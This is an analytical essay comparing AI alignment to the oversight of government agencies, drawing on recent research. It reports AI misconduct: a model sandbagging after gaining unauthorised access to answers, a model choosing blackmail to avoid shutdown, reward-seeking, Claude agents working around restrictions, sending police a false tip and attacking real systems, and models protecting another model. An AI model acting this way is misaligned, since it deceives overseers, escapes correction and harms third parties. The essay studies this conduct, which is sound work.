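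## What the record of agencies suggests about AI systems

Two asylum judges differ in many ways besides their politics, so nobody can be sure why one grants far more claims than the other. Researchers can copy an AI system, change one thing in the copy and compare the results. That makes some questions about drift easier to answer for AI than for agencies.

AI developers face a problem much like a legislature's. They want a system to pursue the goals they intended, even though it may know more than they do, and they call this alignment. The evidence so far mostly concerns language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Many of these models now browse websites and run code with little supervision.

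### Borrowing from administrative law

Courts and legislatures have ways to check agencies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests giving AI systems that help decide how to govern AI similarly limited mandates, requiring them to state their reasons and respond to public comments, and having people review the results. For example, an AI system might propose how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it fully for dangers, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. People might keep closer control of the most serious questions, such as military uses of autonomous AI.

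The argument shows that overseers can do something useful without knowing as much as an expert, but not how well these tools would work on AI. Their record with agencies is mixed. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) offers a separate argument for limited mandates. It proves that a principal should trust an agent with every possible decision only if their values agree almost perfectly. Delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense despite a larger disagreement. Likewise, the biased agency in the earlier example was worth trusting only where the legislature was unsure enough of the right policy. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable system may face different decisions from those a person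 would face, so its record on familiar tasks may be a poor guide.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that training shapes an AI system's objectives more directly than pay, promotion and discipline shape those of agency staff. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, whereas nobody can check whether an official's stated reasons were the real ones. If methods for examining models become reliable, courts could check whether an AI system working inside government pursued the aims of the statute, and agencies would need less paperwork to prove their good faith.

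Caputo describes this possibility as speculative. He also accepts that the broader proposal fails unless the effort needed to check AI systems grows more slowly than their complexity. A model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached a decision, and officials may approve its recommendations without properly checking them.

### Hidden expertise

An agency can exploit information that only it has. The AI counterpart would be a model that conceals what it has done or can do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that a model can conceal an advantage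 from its overseers, but one case cannot show how often this happens. The model stated its reason in this case, but the paper warns that models can act on such reasoning without stating it.

Economists' models of principals and agents are of limited help in judging how much damage hidden knowledge could do. The economist Robin Hanson argued that agents rarely gain as much at their principals' expense as one well-known AI disaster scenario seemed to require. Carlier and Davidson reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the large losses in that scenario occur outside the relationship between principal and agent. In another scenario, the people in charge do not know that the catastrophic action is possible. Few economic models cover that situation, so the literature is poor evidence for or against the second scenario.

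### Acquired goals

Just as officials can pick up goals from their profession or colleagues, AI models can pick them up from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

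The two kinds of model behave identically while the grader rewards what the developers want. Scholars of the Federal Trade Commission had the same difficulty in telling obedience from agreement. To address it, Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

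| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is close to the ideal test of congressional control, in which only the overseer's wishes change. It is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In Downs's terms, it acted more like a climber than a zealot. But developers normally add safety training before they release a model, and the trend varied in strength across the researchers' other tests.

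Training can also instil goals that developers do want. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail them. Anthropic reports that an earlier Claude model chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to train such behaviour away. In one method, the model practised advising people facing ethical dilemmas. Anthropic reports that 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) helped as much as 84 million tokens of practice on situations resembling the test.

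The Forest Service similarly relied on shared professional values in cases its manual did not cover. Training the model on giving advice also improved its own conduct, which is better evidence of a lasting change than the perfect scores that newer Claude models get on the blackmail test, because a model that aimed only to satisfy its grader could also score perfectly. It is less clear how long such gains last. In a later project, Anthropic had AI systems devise the corrective training for other models, but did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

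A model's goal may also slip during a single long task, without any new training. In a 2025 study of goal drift, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing pressures. The best model kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, but all of them drifted to some degree. They became more likely to continue patterns in the preceding text as it grew longer. This looks more like the habitual rule-following of Merton's officials than like an agency's pursuit of its own policy. The models tested are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how much current models drift.

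### Stretched mandates

Agencies sometimes read a broad statute as permission for something the legislature never considered. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a user who tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable and when the system should ask before acting.

The evidence for an AI counterpart to bureaucratic drift is strongest where models work around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or a token, and got around the limits of a web tool. In most cases, the model could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead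 of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In one case, a model had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July 2026 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026). The model exceeded what its developers intended, but nothing suggests that it cared about the murder case, so this is a doubtful example of drift if drift requires the agent to have its own policy preferences. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures, much as a more detailed statute limits an agency, but the people who write instructions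 cannot foresee every web form a model might encounter.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security exercises. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except in some cases in which they tried to end it, and they did not conceal what they did. But the mistaken instructions only partly explain the unauthorised access. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of harm.

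The same model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off its usual security safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

### Allies

An agency with a good reputation and varied supporters can become hard for politicians to overrule. Similarly, an AI model might gain protectors among people or other models. Anthropic's published case studies include models protecting another model and steering a human coworker. Anthropic chose these cases to help developers recognise and measure such failures, so the cases do not show how common the behaviour is. Each of the four security incidents involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with others, but this is weak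 evidence of what large groups of models would do.

None of these cases resembles the coalition of ranchers, scientists and women's clubs that supported Pinchot. Users' attachment to a product may be a closer parallel. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because many had complained. The complaints made it harder for the company to withdraw the model, even though the model had not organised them.

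### A change of principal

A new government can turn an agency away from the purpose of its statute. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models how AI could make this easier. A government that uses AI for official decisions needs stable rules for which decisions pass review and which it must examine further. These rules help overseers detect violations, but a later government inherits them and can learn from experience which harmful actions still pass. In this model, the insiders who exploit the rules are human politicians using the AI system as a tool.

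In Peterson's model, more standardised review makes open abuse harder, though each further step helps less, and makes abuse that looks lawful easier. The invented numbers below show how the overall risk can fall and then rise. The last column is the chance that at least one kind of abuse succeeds, if the two are independent.

| Standardisation of review | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
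|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| High | 10% | 40% | 46% |

The chance of abuse that looks lawful also depends on how many attempts the government can make. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of passing review and lasting long enough to do damage. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 18 percent with 20 attempts and about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) with 200. Peterson therefore recommends safeguards that limit repeated attempts, separate the people who test decisions from those who carry them out, and provide quick remedies.

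This is a theoretical result, but it complicates Caputo's case for reasons and records, because a later government can study them too. It also shows a benefit of independent-minded staff. A leader who wants to misuse an ordinary agency must persuade many officials, some of whom may refuse or tell the press, whereas an obedient AI system could process all the cases itself. As a partial remedy, Caputo's 2026 article proposes that an agency go through a new public procedure if an update to an AI system effectively changes the rule it applies.

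### How AI systems differ from officials

Developers can inspect the work of AI systems on a scale that no legislature could match with an agency. After its first security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. But an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed an incident from January 2026 because it left out some tests that had internet access. Claude may also share the weaknesses of the Claude models it reviews.

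When developers retrain a model, a successful correction reaches every copy, whereas an agency has to persuade or replace its staff one at a time. However, a mistake in training also reaches every copy. Disagreement among officials can produce unfair results, as it did in the asylum courts, but it also makes it less likely that everyone will make the same error.

Speed mostly favours the AI system over its human overseers. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years and drew 700,000 comments, according to Caputo. The delay was expensive, but it gave opponents plenty of time to object. A model, by contrast, can act thousands of times before a person notices. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems that act so fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring,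 if people can trust them.

Officials also share many motives with the people who oversee them. They need an income, care what colleagues think and want to stay out of prison. A model has no salary or pension to lose, so legal penalties have to fall on the people or companies responsible for it. Theories that officials seek bigger budgets or more interesting work are therefore little help in predicting what a model will pursue.

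Officials' views also usually change slowly, as the voter registration data suggested, so evidence from one presidency is often useful in the next. But developers may replace an AI model within months, and the new version can behave quite differently from the one researchers tested.
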